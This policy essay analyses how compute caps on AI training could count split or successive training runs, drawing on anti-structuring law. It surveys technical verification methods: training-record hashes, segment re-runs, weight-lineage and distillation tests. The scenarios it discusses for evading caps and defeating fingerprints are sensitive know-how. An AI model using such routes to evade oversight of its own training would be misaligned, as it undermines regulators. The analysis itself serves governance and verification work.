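Under the one-third test, a model can also exceed the threshold without any company being responsible for its total compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2.9×10^24. The total is 1.19×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. A third company could then add more. The guidelines do not specify whether its compute should be compared with that of the original model or of the second company's version, or how to treat one company that makes several modifications in a row. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could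 still decide that a smaller modification changed the model's capabilities enough to make the company that modified it a provider.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed limit for modifications. It would have covered any model made by using at least 3×10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. One version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have let a new state body set the compute limit from 2027. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the fixed limit is close to the EU's one-third limit. For one trained with 10^27, it is less than a tenth of the EU's limit, so a company could do far more training under the EU rule before becoming responsible.

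SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifications. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 5×10^25, the model's total is 1.4×10^26, but neither company has used 10^26 itself. On the most natural reading, the model is a frontier model but has no frontier developer. A court might instead count the original run toward the second company's total, because the sentence on counting compute includes that run and doesn't specify who must have carried it out.

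New York's amended law has the same gap, but it defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that planned the division together could count as one developer. California's definitions include no such provision. Both states count affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million a year above which a developer is "large" and has heavier duties. Neither law has a similar rule for affiliates' compute.

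## Rules against splitting an activity to stay under a limit

A developer can stay under a compute limit by dividing its training into pieces. People have long split cash transactions, road projects and company mergers for the same reason. Some laws add up the pieces according to a fixed rule, and some make it a crime to split an activity in order to stay under a limit. Others let an official or a court decide whether the pieces are one project.

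### Adding up a day's cash

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. In the mid-1980s it was unclear when they had to add separate transactions together. One defendant bought six cashier's checks, totaling $50,000, from six banks in three days, and an appeals court held that none of the banks had to report the purchases. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the federal appeals court in Boston listed several similar cases, including one with 14 checks of about $9,900 from 14 institutions.

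In 1987 the Treasury wrote into its regulations an aggregation rule that had previously appeared only in the instructions on the reporting form, according to a notice from FINRA, which regulates brokers. The current text, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person, and if the cash paid in, or the cash paid out, comes to more than $10,000 in one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count together. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count on the next business day, so $4,000 deposited on each of Saturday, Sunday and Monday makes a reportable $12,000 on Monday.

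This rule applies regardless of motive, as do the PNET's thresholds of five seconds and 40 km. The rule's window is fixed, so $9,000 on Monday afternoon and $9,000 on Tuesday morning are not added together, although they are less than a day apart.

The bank has the duty to report, and if it fails to, prosecutors have to prove what it knew, as they did in the Bank of New England case. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received a single bundle of more than $10,000 in cash. The court did not need the new aggregation rule, because it saw each bundle as one transaction under the old one. It also had to decide whether the bank knew it should file reports. The judge had told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and another employee knew the rest, the bank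 knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts and acquitted McDonough. The appeals court upheld the judge's instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

A cloud company that rents out chips might be in a similar position under a compute cap. If its billing staff know that two accounts belong to one customer, and its engineers know that the second account's job started from the first account's weights, then on the court's reasoning the company knows both facts.

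The bank rule applies to a lot of honest conduct. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes office, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and later that day deposits $6,000 for an employer. If the bank knows that the same person made both deposits, it has to file a report. This does little harm because the report is the only consequence. Under a cap, if two activities happened to exceed the limit together in this way, the second would be unlawful.

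The rule misses anyone who spreads the cash over several days or banks, as well as transactions the bank has no way of connecting.

### Making the purpose a crime

Congress had dealt with those cases in 1986 by banning structuring itself. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote in a court brief that the new law was explicitly meant to overrule decisions such as the one about the six banks. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone to structure a transaction, try to structure one or help someone else do it "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the person is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

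The ban on structuring has no time window. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that American bank examiners use, structuring can involve any amount of cash, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. The transactions need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

The outcome therefore depends on what prosecutors must prove about the person's state of mind. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned Waldemar Ratzlaf, who lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino in October 1988. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official explained that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee to visit nearby banks. When Ratzlaf learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought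 checks for $9,500 each from different banks and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt.

Ratzlaf admitted splitting the cash to avoid the reports. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. At the time, the law punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the majority held that this required proof that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that splitting cash transactions is not always sinister. A shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to keep their wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also pointed out that splitting is often legal. An 1862 law put a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more, and the Court had held in 1873 that someone who owed $20 could avoid the tax by writing two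 $10 checks.

Justice Harry Blackmun replied for the minority that someone who splits up tens of thousands of dollars specifically to avoid a bank's report already knows that the law regulates cash. He thought that depriving the government of information it was entitled to was not innocent enough to require prosecutors to prove anything more.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a page from its manual for prosecutors, reports that many pending cases collapsed after the decision because investigators had not looked for evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal. In September 1994, eight months after the ruling, Congress agreed with the minority and removed the word "willfully" for this offense. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report.

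Under that standard, Ginsburg's shopkeeper is probably a criminal, even if the money is clean and the taxes are paid. The government conceded this while defending the same standard during the argument in *Ratzlaf*. But a shopkeeper who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday because that was the amount in the till has done nothing wrong. The FFIEC uses almost this example to warn banks against assuming that a customer is structuring. The ban's main weakness is that a careful splitter can look just like this shopkeeper.

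The government still relies on banks to find people who split cash across days. Banks do not have to add up deposits from different days for the $10,000 report, but FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) explains that they must file a separate report if they suspect structuring and at least $5,000 is involved. The fixed rule handles deposits split within one day with little effort, while the criminal ban covers those split over a longer period.

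### Looking at the whole project

European environmental law requires an assessment before any project likely to have significant effects on the environment. For many kinds of project, governments may set thresholds to decide which ones need an assessment. Ireland set a threshold of 70 hectares for new forests. Its aggregation rule also counted toward the threshold any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted, or had paid others to plant, in the previous three years.

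In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice found the Irish thresholds unlawful, partly because they did not prevent splitting. The three-year rule stopped one developer from planting a forest in stages, but neighbors could each plant 70 hectares without an assessment. Thirty of them could have covered an area the size of the Pettigo Plateau, a bog of about 2,097 hectares that was one of the places in the case.

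Small projects can add up to damage even when nobody is trying to avoid the rules. In the Burren, an area of rare limestone landscape, a survey found 59 sites where people had recently bulldozed the rock to make pasture. The sites totaled 256 hectares but averaged only a little over 4, far below the 100 hectares at which Ireland required an assessment for such work, so none of them had needed one.

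Ireland objected that the Commission had not shown that anyone had abused the thresholds. The court replied that the Commission didn't need to, because the fault lay in the wording of the Irish rules and the directive was meant to prevent environmental damage before it happened. Ireland also argued that requiring assessments for very small bogs would end traditional turf cutting, because an assessment would cost more than the turf was worth. A test of combined effects can catch honest conduct like this, since a small turf cutter has no control over what the neighbors do.

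In a later case, Madrid was rebuilding nearly all of its ring road, the M-30, and divided the work into 15 projects. Regional rules required an assessment for work on more than 5 km of existing road. The whole scheme was far longer than that, but only one of the 15 projects exceeded the limit. The city denied intending to avoid the directive. The CJEU's decision in *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008) did not depend on whether that was true. The court told the Spanish judge to consider whether the projects belonged together because of their "geographical proximity, their similarities and their interactions", and whether their combined effects were likely to be significant.

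Opponents of a project therefore have to show that its parts are connected, but not why the developer separated them. Countries also cannot divide a project at a border. In another case the CJEU held that a high-voltage power line more than 15 km long needs an assessment even if less than 15 km of it is in one member state.

This approach is slow and hard to predict. The road was almost complete by the time of the Madrid ruling, according to Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*. A developer also cannot know in advance how a judge will weigh proximity against similarity. Splitting is most likely to succeed when the parts are far apart, look different or seem to work independently.

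The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement requires public bodies to follow EU tendering rules for contracts above certain values. Article 5 forbids them to choose a method of estimating a contract's value with the intention of escaping those rules. It also forbids them to subdivide a purchase if the effect is to escape the rules, unless they can justify the division with objective reasons. A city that buys school furniture in two batches because the second school does not exist yet probably has such a reason, but simply preferring smaller contracts probably wouldn't count.

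American merger law considers both the purpose and the substance of a deal. Companies have to notify the government of large mergers before completing them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), the authorities disregard any transaction or device used for the purpose of avoiding this duty, and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction". The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured* reports that the Federal Trade Commission looks at whether the companies had reasons other than avoidance for structuring a deal as they did. Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $5 million to settle charges that they had arranged the sale of Toshiba's medical business in a way that avoided notification.

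Companies that can give a believable business reason have a good chance under this rule, even if it was not their main reason. But they cannot fully rely on past advice. In 2003 the FTC's staff said that special dividends (one-off payments to shareholders) could never count as avoidance devices, and later withdrew that advice.

### One training run in two halves

Suppose a treaty prohibits any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A developer plans a run of 1.2×10^26, stops after 6×10^25, saves the weights and starts a second run of 6×10^25 from them.

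The table shows how three possible anti-splitting rules would apply to this case and some variations. The fixed rule adds up a developer's runs when less than 90 days pass between the end of one and the start of the next. The ban makes it a crime to divide a run in order to evade the limit. The test of substance uses the three factors from the Madrid case.

| What happens | Fixed 90-day rule | Ban on purposeful splitting | Test of substance |
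|---|---|---|---|
| The second run starts a week later | One run, over the limit | Illegal if a prosecutor can prove the purpose | One run, over the limit |
| The second run starts six months later | Two lawful runs | Still illegal, but harder to prove | One run, over the limit |
| An unrelated company does the second run | Two lawful runs | Lawful unless the companies planned it together | Probably one run, but it is unclear who is responsible |
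| The developer trains two unrelated models, a week apart | One run, over the limit | Lawful | Probably two lawful runs |

The fixed rule is the easiest to apply, because an inspector needs only the dates, the amount of compute and the developer's name. But the window used for cash is too short for training. Cash changes hands in a moment, whereas 50,000 H100 chips running at 50 percent of their top speed would need about 28 days for each half of this run. They would perform about 2.1×10^24 FLOP a day, so a daily total would never come near the limit. The rule therefore has to count whole runs and measure the gap between them.

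That creates a different problem for a large developer, which may never go 90 days without training something. Its runs would form an unbroken chain, like explosions in a PNET group, and the limit on one run would become a limit on everything the company ever trains. A shorter window would reduce this problem but would be easier to wait out. A fixed rule could instead add runs together when one builds on the weights of another, as the European guidelines do when a developer reuses a model. It would then count both halves of the planned run together, however long the gap between them, and count the two unrelated models separately.

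Under the ban, a prosecutor would look for evidence of the original plan, such as a budget for 1.2×10^26 FLOP or a message about staying below the limit. If the ban covered attempts, as the one on structuring cash does, the developer might be guilty before the second run began, with only 60 percent of the permitted compute used. The dispute in *Ratzlaf*, over whether a defendant must know that splitting cash is a crime, would probably matter less here, because a company that can afford a run of this size has lawyers who will have read the treaty.

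Suppose the developer had planned only the first run, then tested the model, liked the results and decided to continue. The weights and the compute are the same as before, but the developer did not split the training on purpose, so the ban does not apply. This is a serious gap if the cap is meant to limit how capable models become. Something similar happened at Clonfinane Bog, one of the places in the Irish case. Peat extraction began there in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, the threshold for an assessment. It had grown past 50 hectares by 1996, when someone first asked whether the work needed an assessment.

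A ban on splitting also requires a definition of the whole. Structuring cash usually means breaking up a single sum of more than $10,000. A developer that plans a run of 9×10^25 FLOP because the limit is 10^26 also has the limit in mind, but it is obeying the rule. To distinguish this developer from one that splits a larger run, a court must already know what counts as one run, and the ban was supposed to help answer that question.

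The test of substance gives the clearest grounds for counting the two halves together, because the second run starts from the weights that the first produced. Most sections of a road interact less closely than that. Whether the developer planned this from the beginning doesn't matter under the European environmental cases, but it might under the American merger rule. Almost any developer could say that it stopped halfway to see how the first model performed before paying for more training. That is a sensible reason, but a cap that accepted such reasons would stop very few developers.

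An environmental assessment can sometimes still lead to changes after work has begun, but a regulator cannot recall a finished model by ruling late. To apply a test of substance under a cap, the regulator would therefore probably have to approve each run before it starts, based on the developer's description of the starting weights and planned compute.

### A six-month gap

Waiting six months between runs gets around the 90-day rule. A three-year window like Ireland's would cover that gap, but it would also link many more unrelated runs.

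A six-month gap between two training runs makes no legal difference under a ban on structuring, because structuring can take place over any number of days. But the gap does help the defense. In six months the developer may have bought new chips, collected better data and replaced half the team, any of which could explain why the second run began when it did. Without a written plan to split the training, a prosecutor would be in much the same position as a bank looking at deposits made on Monday and Wednesday, but with a much longer gap to explain.

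Six months should count for little under the test of substance, because saved weights do not change. Two sections of road, by contrast, may become less connected over time as the city around them changes.

### A second company

If another company carries out the second run, a fixed rule has to determine whether the two companies are really separate. Under FinCEN's 2012 guidance, banks presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can set this presumption aside if, for example, the businesses have the same staff and address, or if one repeatedly pays the other's bills. A compute regulator could similarly ask who paid for the chips, whose engineers ran the job, and who controls the finished weights.

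These questions would expose a shell company, but they would not help when the second developer is really separate. If a stranger downloads openly released weights and trains them further, neither developer's run is by or on behalf of the other, so the fixed rule counts the runs separately. Ireland's forestry rule had the same flaw.

The ban covers people who help with the splitting. Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf, his wife, and the casino employee who went along to the banks. If the first developer hands over its weights under an agreement that the second will complete the run, both could be guilty. If the second developer acts alone, neither is guilty, because each did only what it intended to do and stayed within the limit.

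A test of substance can treat the two runs as one even if different companies carried them out, since the court in the Irish case looked at the combined effects of many landowners. Assigning responsibility is harder, because the first company may not have known that anyone would continue its work. Holding the second company responsible would be fairer, since its run is the one that takes the model over the limit, but it may be unable to find out how much compute the first used.

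A developer could also sell its weights to a second company, let the buyer do the second run and buy the result back a month later. A lawyer's letter to the FTC describes an earlier staff opinion that, under the merger rule, a change of ownership before a deal could be an avoidance device if it was a sham or if the parties reversed it shortly afterwards. A regulator taking the same view would ignore the sale and count both runs as the first developer's. It would have a much weaker case for doing so if the buyer kept the weights and used them in its own products.

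## Evidence that separate computing jobs belong to one model

A regulator who counts two training runs together because the second started from the first one's weights has to prove that link. The PNET's observers needed instruments to separate explosions that went off together, whereas an inspector of training runs has to connect jobs that may have run months apart, on different chips and for different owners. Evidence of the connection can come from the developer's records or from the models themselves.

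### Records that an inspector can re-run

Some developers already publish compute figures for each stage of training. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the European Commission's chip-time method to every stage. The larger Thomson model took 4.6×10^23 FLOP. For reinforcement learning, the developer also counted the 32 chips that ran the model scoring the outputs. But these are the developer's own figures, and a table that omitted a whole stage could look just as complete.

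A stronger record links the figures to the weights. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and computes its hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the file. Handing over each hash as training proceeds commits the developer to its checkpoints without revealing them. If one job's record ends with the hash that begins another's, the second job continued the first.

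To check a record, an inspector picks a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the recorded data in the recorded order, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the segment's end. The inspector re-runs only some of the segments, because re-running all of them would take as much computing as the original training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed this method mainly for ownership disputes, so that a company could prove it had trained a model that someone else had stolen.

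Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built this into a system for enforcing limits on training. Each AI chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounts for each hash. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. For a developer with 100,000 chips about as fast as an H100 and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, Shavit estimates that checking about 770 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days. The estimate assumes that the run reaches twice the limit, because a hash saved before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation.

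Shavit also anticipated that a developer might report one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the last had ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposed requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. An inspector can regenerate such weights, and a developer has no practical way to find a seed that produces trained weights. This rule, taken literally, would also forbid honest continued training. A cap that allowed continued training would need every record to begin with either a seed or the final hash of an earlier record.

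### Finding a join between two runs

A developer could also hide earlier training by joining the records of two runs. The record would start from an honest seed, then jump partway through to weights from another run whose early training the developer never declared. Re-running random segments is a poor way to find such a join. The chance of finding at least one false segment is

chance = 1 − (1 − s)^k

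where s is the share of segments that are false and k is the number the inspector re-runs. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, derive this formula for fabricated segments and report that it roughly matches their measurements. If a tenth of the record is false, 22 re-runs give a 90 percent chance of finding out. But a join may affect only one segment, and in a record of 1,000 segments, 22 re-runs would find it about 2 percent of the time.

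The inspector therefore needs a test that takes little enough compute to use on every segment. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried two such tests on a model with 124 million weights. The first measures how far the weights move in each segment, because they jump abruptly at a join. The second measures how well the model predicts its recent training data. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage fades gradually. After a join, the model lacks this advantage on the data that supposedly came just before. If the inspector samples 1 percent of the data, the tests use about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training.

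Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This limitation matters more for a rule about copyrighted or dangerous data than for a compute cap, because training on a little extra data takes little compute.

### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the numbers. Different chips add in different orders, and *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even the same hardware can produce different results when it schedules the work differently. An inspector who demanded an exact match would reject some honest developers, but a generous tolerance leaves room for cheating. Nguyen and colleagues tested a system on models with at most 500,000 weights, and it rejected between 0 and 4.4 percent of honest runs, depending on the type of model.

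Exact matching is possible, but it slows training. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters using software that fixes the order of every sum. Anyone can replay any step on ordinary hardware and get the same result to the last bit. On 48 H100 chips, the software processed about 217,000 tokens a second, compared with 1.14 million for standard software. Hashing the weights after every step reduced the 217,000 to 169,000, though Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of that further slowdown. Developers of a small open model may accept a fivefold slowdown, but few would accept it for a run that already costs $100 million.

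Developers also have good reasons not to show an inspector their weights and data. Shavit suggests re-running segments on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of such partial re-running as "medium" and estimates that it would take one to five years to develop.

Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about data without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover every training step and can be combined into one certificate for the whole run. These proofs require a lot of computation, so the natural place to start is fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model. A proof that requires less computation, like the one in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), shows that a hidden set of weights achieves a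 stated score on chosen text. The computation it requires need not grow with the number of training steps, but it is little use for a compute cap because it cannot show how many steps there were.

### Reinforcement learning and undeclared jobs

The best protection against invented records is to make the developer commit to its training data, in a random order, before training starts. That doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data during training. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their method. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think inspectors might solve the problem by checking how the model generated the data. For now this is a large gap, because some developers put so much compute into reinforcement learning.

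An inspector could at least check a sample of rollouts by running the same prompts through the recorded weights and comparing the outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that re-running 50 batches of outputs a day from a large commercial service would take about a hundred-thousandth of the service's compute, which three server processors could supply. The estimate is for text served to customers, but it should also apply to rollouts. The record would have to identify which weights produced each token, because a system like Cursor's replaces the weights partway through a rollout.

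*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company commits to hashes of intermediate results, and the customer later chooses which layers and steps to recompute in secure hardware. A regulator might be able to use the same method when a developer trains on rented chips.

Even a fully accurate record of one job can't rule out another job that the developer never declared. Baker and colleagues therefore propose using measurements such as electricity use to compare the declared compute with what the developer's chips could have performed. Much of the equipment this requires does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

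### Comparing two sets of weights

When records are missing or suspect, an inspector can compare the models themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models began from separate random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, whose order is set by the random starting weights. Training changes the units but generally leaves them in place. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models share an origin, matching units tend to be in the same position in both models, and if they don't, the positions are unrelated.

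The test then calculates a p-value, the chance that unrelated models would match at least this well. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the same design. Their tests identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values in the strongest tests too small for the computer to represent. For unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, so a threshold of 5 percent would wrongly flag about 7 of the 141 unrelated pairs. But the p-values for related pairs are so small that an inspector could set the threshold at one in a billion and still catch them all.

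The link also held after a lot of further training. Llemma, one of the related models, was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, equal to 37.5 percent of Llama 2's own training. That is slightly more than the one-third at which the European Commission treats a modified model as a new one. The result may not extend to a model like Composer 2.5, whose later training used over five times the compute of its base.

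*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) also reports that all the weight-based methods it compared separated related from unrelated models perfectly on clean benchmarks. On the paper's own scale, where 1 is a complete match, a small model scored 0.98 after one round of fine-tuning and at least 0.855 after pruning, which removes some of the weights. Heavier changes can make related models harder to identify. In *SELF* (2025), two older methods missed some heavily fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, although the paper's own method found them.

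These results mostly concern developers who weren't trying to hide anything. Someone who deliberately rearranges a model can defeat the simplest tests. Zhu and colleagues offer a sturdier version that still recognized a model after they retrained any one of its 32 main blocks from scratch, though it no longer gives exact p-values. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a scan that takes two minutes on a laptop, but warns that attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers once considered robust.

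A positive result shows only that models have a common origin. If two companies separately fine-tuned Llama 2, their models would test as related even if the companies had no contact. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a method for determining which model came first. A model predicts its own fine-tuning examples unusually well, and so do models built on it. The method needs only the probabilities that each model gives to chosen texts, and the researchers tested it on 25 family trees. Even a correct tree does not show how much compute each step used.

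### When the inspector can only ask questions

Many companies never release their models' weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only a model's answers. The tester gives a suspected parent and child the same random prompts and counts how often both produce the same next token, then compares the child with unrelated "control" models in the same way. If the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any control, the tester concludes that it descends from that parent.

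The tests covered more than 600 models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, they identified 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and between 90 and 95 percent of the reported links were real. On the more varied of the two collections of models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derived models found from 56 to 77 percent, but lowered the share of reported links that were real from 95 to 92 percent. The larger sample also picked up similarities between unrelated models, which can arise when developers train on similar data.

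With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than a tenth of the reported links in that collection were real. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which also uses only outputs, assigned 59.5 percent of 163 models to the right family, compared with 18.4 percent by chance. Such results could help an inspector decide whose records to examine, but a regulator should not ban a model on this evidence alone.

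### Signs of a teacher

Tests for shared weights do not detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues define a student as independent of its teacher if it began from its own random weights, and *Training Leaves Traces* includes distilled students among its unrelated models. In the earlier example of twelve specialists and a student built on one base, a weight test would connect all thirteen models to the base but would not show whether the student had learned from the specialists.

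Distillation tests instead look for signs that a model was trained on another model's outputs. A model usually predicts text it was trained on better than similar text it wasn't trained on, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) bases its test on this difference. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) examines the probability a distilled model assigns to each word in its answers. More of these probabilities are close to 1 when the question was in the model's training data.

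Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, measured the risk of falsely accusing someone of distilling a model. They trained some small models on a teacher model's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then recorded how well each predicted the teacher's reasoning. Comparing a suspect model's score with the scores of these two groups gives a p-value. The test identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 2 percent, so it should wrongly flag about one independent model in fifty.

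That is a good result for a preliminary study, but it covers only one teacher model, with 7 billion parameters, and suspect models with 3 billion. The inspector has to suspect a particular teacher, obtain its reasoning and train comparison models, which would be expensive at the scale of the largest models. The comparison is also less clear if the suspect learned from a different teacher with a similar style, or picked up the teacher's text from the web.

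The teacher's owner may have better evidence. It can mark its outputs with a hidden statistical pattern, or look through its customer records, as Anthropic could when it counted millions of exchanges with Claude. But customer records show only what a customer collected, and the customer may have discarded most of it before training.

### What a counting rule can rely on

An aggregation rule needs evidence of both the link and the amount of compute. The table shows where an inspector could find each.

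| What the rule counts | Evidence of the link | Evidence of the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training of the same weights | Strong, if the inspector has both sets of weights | Training records |
| Models merged into the final one | Fairly good, if the inspector has the original weights | Training records for each original model |
| Running a teacher to write training text | Early tests, if the inspector suspects a particular teacher | Generation records, and the teacher's size |
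| A teacher's own training | The same early tests | The teacher's developer |
| Rollouts and synthetic text that the developer discarded | Records only | Records and chip time |

A rule that counts shared weights is therefore much easier to enforce than one that counts teachers. If a developer splits a run in two, waiting six months or changing the owner doesn't make the two sets of weights any less similar. But the comparison is possible only if the developer keeps the weights from the first run. A hash is not enough, because it shows only whether two files are identical, and any further training changes it completely. Storage would be a real expense, since Shavit notes that each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes.

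Once an inspector has shown that the jobs belong to one model, the rule could reasonably require the developer to produce records for every step. If the developer can't, the rule needs a default figure for the missing compute. The European Commission already has a similar default for companies that modify a model without knowing how much compute its original training used.

A rule that counts teacher models would depend mostly on honest declarations. A distillation test might expose a developer that denied using a particular teacher, but it would not show whether the student had trained on a million of the teacher's tokens or a billion. Text that the developer generated and then discarded is even harder to detect, because it may leave no trace in the finished model. An inspector enforcing the European rule on private synthetic text could find evidence of discarded text only in the developer's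 logs or in chip time that the developer cannot otherwise explain.

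## Candidate units for a cap on training compute

Two 100 kt charges fired together release 200 kt, but neither device is more powerful than it would have been alone, and the pair does not show a designer how a 200 kt weapon performs. The PNET grouped such explosions because distant instruments could not measure them separately. (Charges in a row do help one another dig, but the treaty limited yields, not trenches.)

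Successive training jobs on the same weights build one stronger model. If a developer trains a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and later trains it with another 6×10^25, the second job starts from the weights the first produced, and the final model may be about as good as one trained in a single run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP. A rule based on time and distance, like the PNET's, would therefore group the wrong jobs. It would add together two unrelated jobs that ran in the same building on the same day, and it would count two halves of one run separately if they took place six months apart.

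Distance is no better a boundary than time, because one job can run in several places. Cursor's rollouts, for example, came from clusters on two continents. Pretraining is harder to spread across sites, because they have to combine their corrections to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, which takes 64 seconds to send over a 25-gigabit-per-second link. If a training step takes ten seconds, sending corrections after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time. Each site can instead train its own copy for, say, 500 steps before the sites average their copies. The transfer then adds about a minute to every 83 minutes of training, though the model may learn a little less from each step.

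The table compares six possible units.

| Unit | Catches | Misses | Counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous job | A single large run | A run split by a pause | Nothing |
| One weight lineage | Split runs, whoever carries them out | Distillation and synthetic data | A shared base, once for each model built on it |
| A lineage with its ancestors | Distillation and synthetic data too | Lessons from experiments | A teacher, once for each student |
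| A developer's total per year | All its training, including failed experiments | Training by other companies or in other years | Rented chips, if both owner and customer report them |
| A facility's capacity | Any large concentration of chips | Slow training, and hidden links between small sites | Nothing, if each chip belongs to one cluster |
| A measured property of the finished model | Anything that improves the measured result | Abilities outside the measurement | Nothing |

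### Jobs, lineages and ancestors

Proposals for a cap usually use the training run as the unit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent runs above a critical threshold, either by restricting access to chips or by controlling how large clusters operate. A limit on each run is simple to write, but a developer can easily evade it by stopping the job and starting another. Adding a clause about restarts from saved weights would change the unit from the run to the weight lineage.

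People also disagree about which compute to include. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that some would count only pretraining, while others would add post-training and even the compute used to run the finished model. Including the compute used to run the model would make a poor cap on training, because the total would grow with the model's popularity even though its weights stayed the same after release. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 6×10^24 FLOP. Generating 10^14 tokens for customers with that model takes 2×10^25 FLOP, more than three times as much.

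The counting rules in Europe and California come closest to using the weight lineage as the unit, but they trigger duties rather than prohibit training. Europe also counts the compute that ancestor models use to generate private synthetic text. New York briefly covered distilled models based on their teachers, without adding up the compute. Distillation is the obvious way around a limit on the weight lineage. A limit that counts all ancestors would assign even a weak student its teacher's full compute.

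### A developer's total

A limit on the total compute a company uses for training avoids the need to determine which models were derived from which. If a company trains twelve specialist models and distills them into one student, the total already includes all thirteen training runs. But the total would also combine runs for thirteen unrelated models, and if a company starts from someone else's weights, the compute used to train them doesn't count toward its limit.

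The nearest proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to improving AI capabilities. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They expect this delay to be insufficient by itself and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

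A share does not limit the size of any model. If a company's chips perform 10^28 FLOP in a year, a 15 percent share is 1.5×10^27 FLOP. The company could use this for fifteen runs of 10^26 FLOP or for one run fifteen times as large. It could also raise its allowance by buying more chips. An absolute yearly total would not increase with the number of chips, but a developer could still start training a model in December and continue in January with a new allowance.

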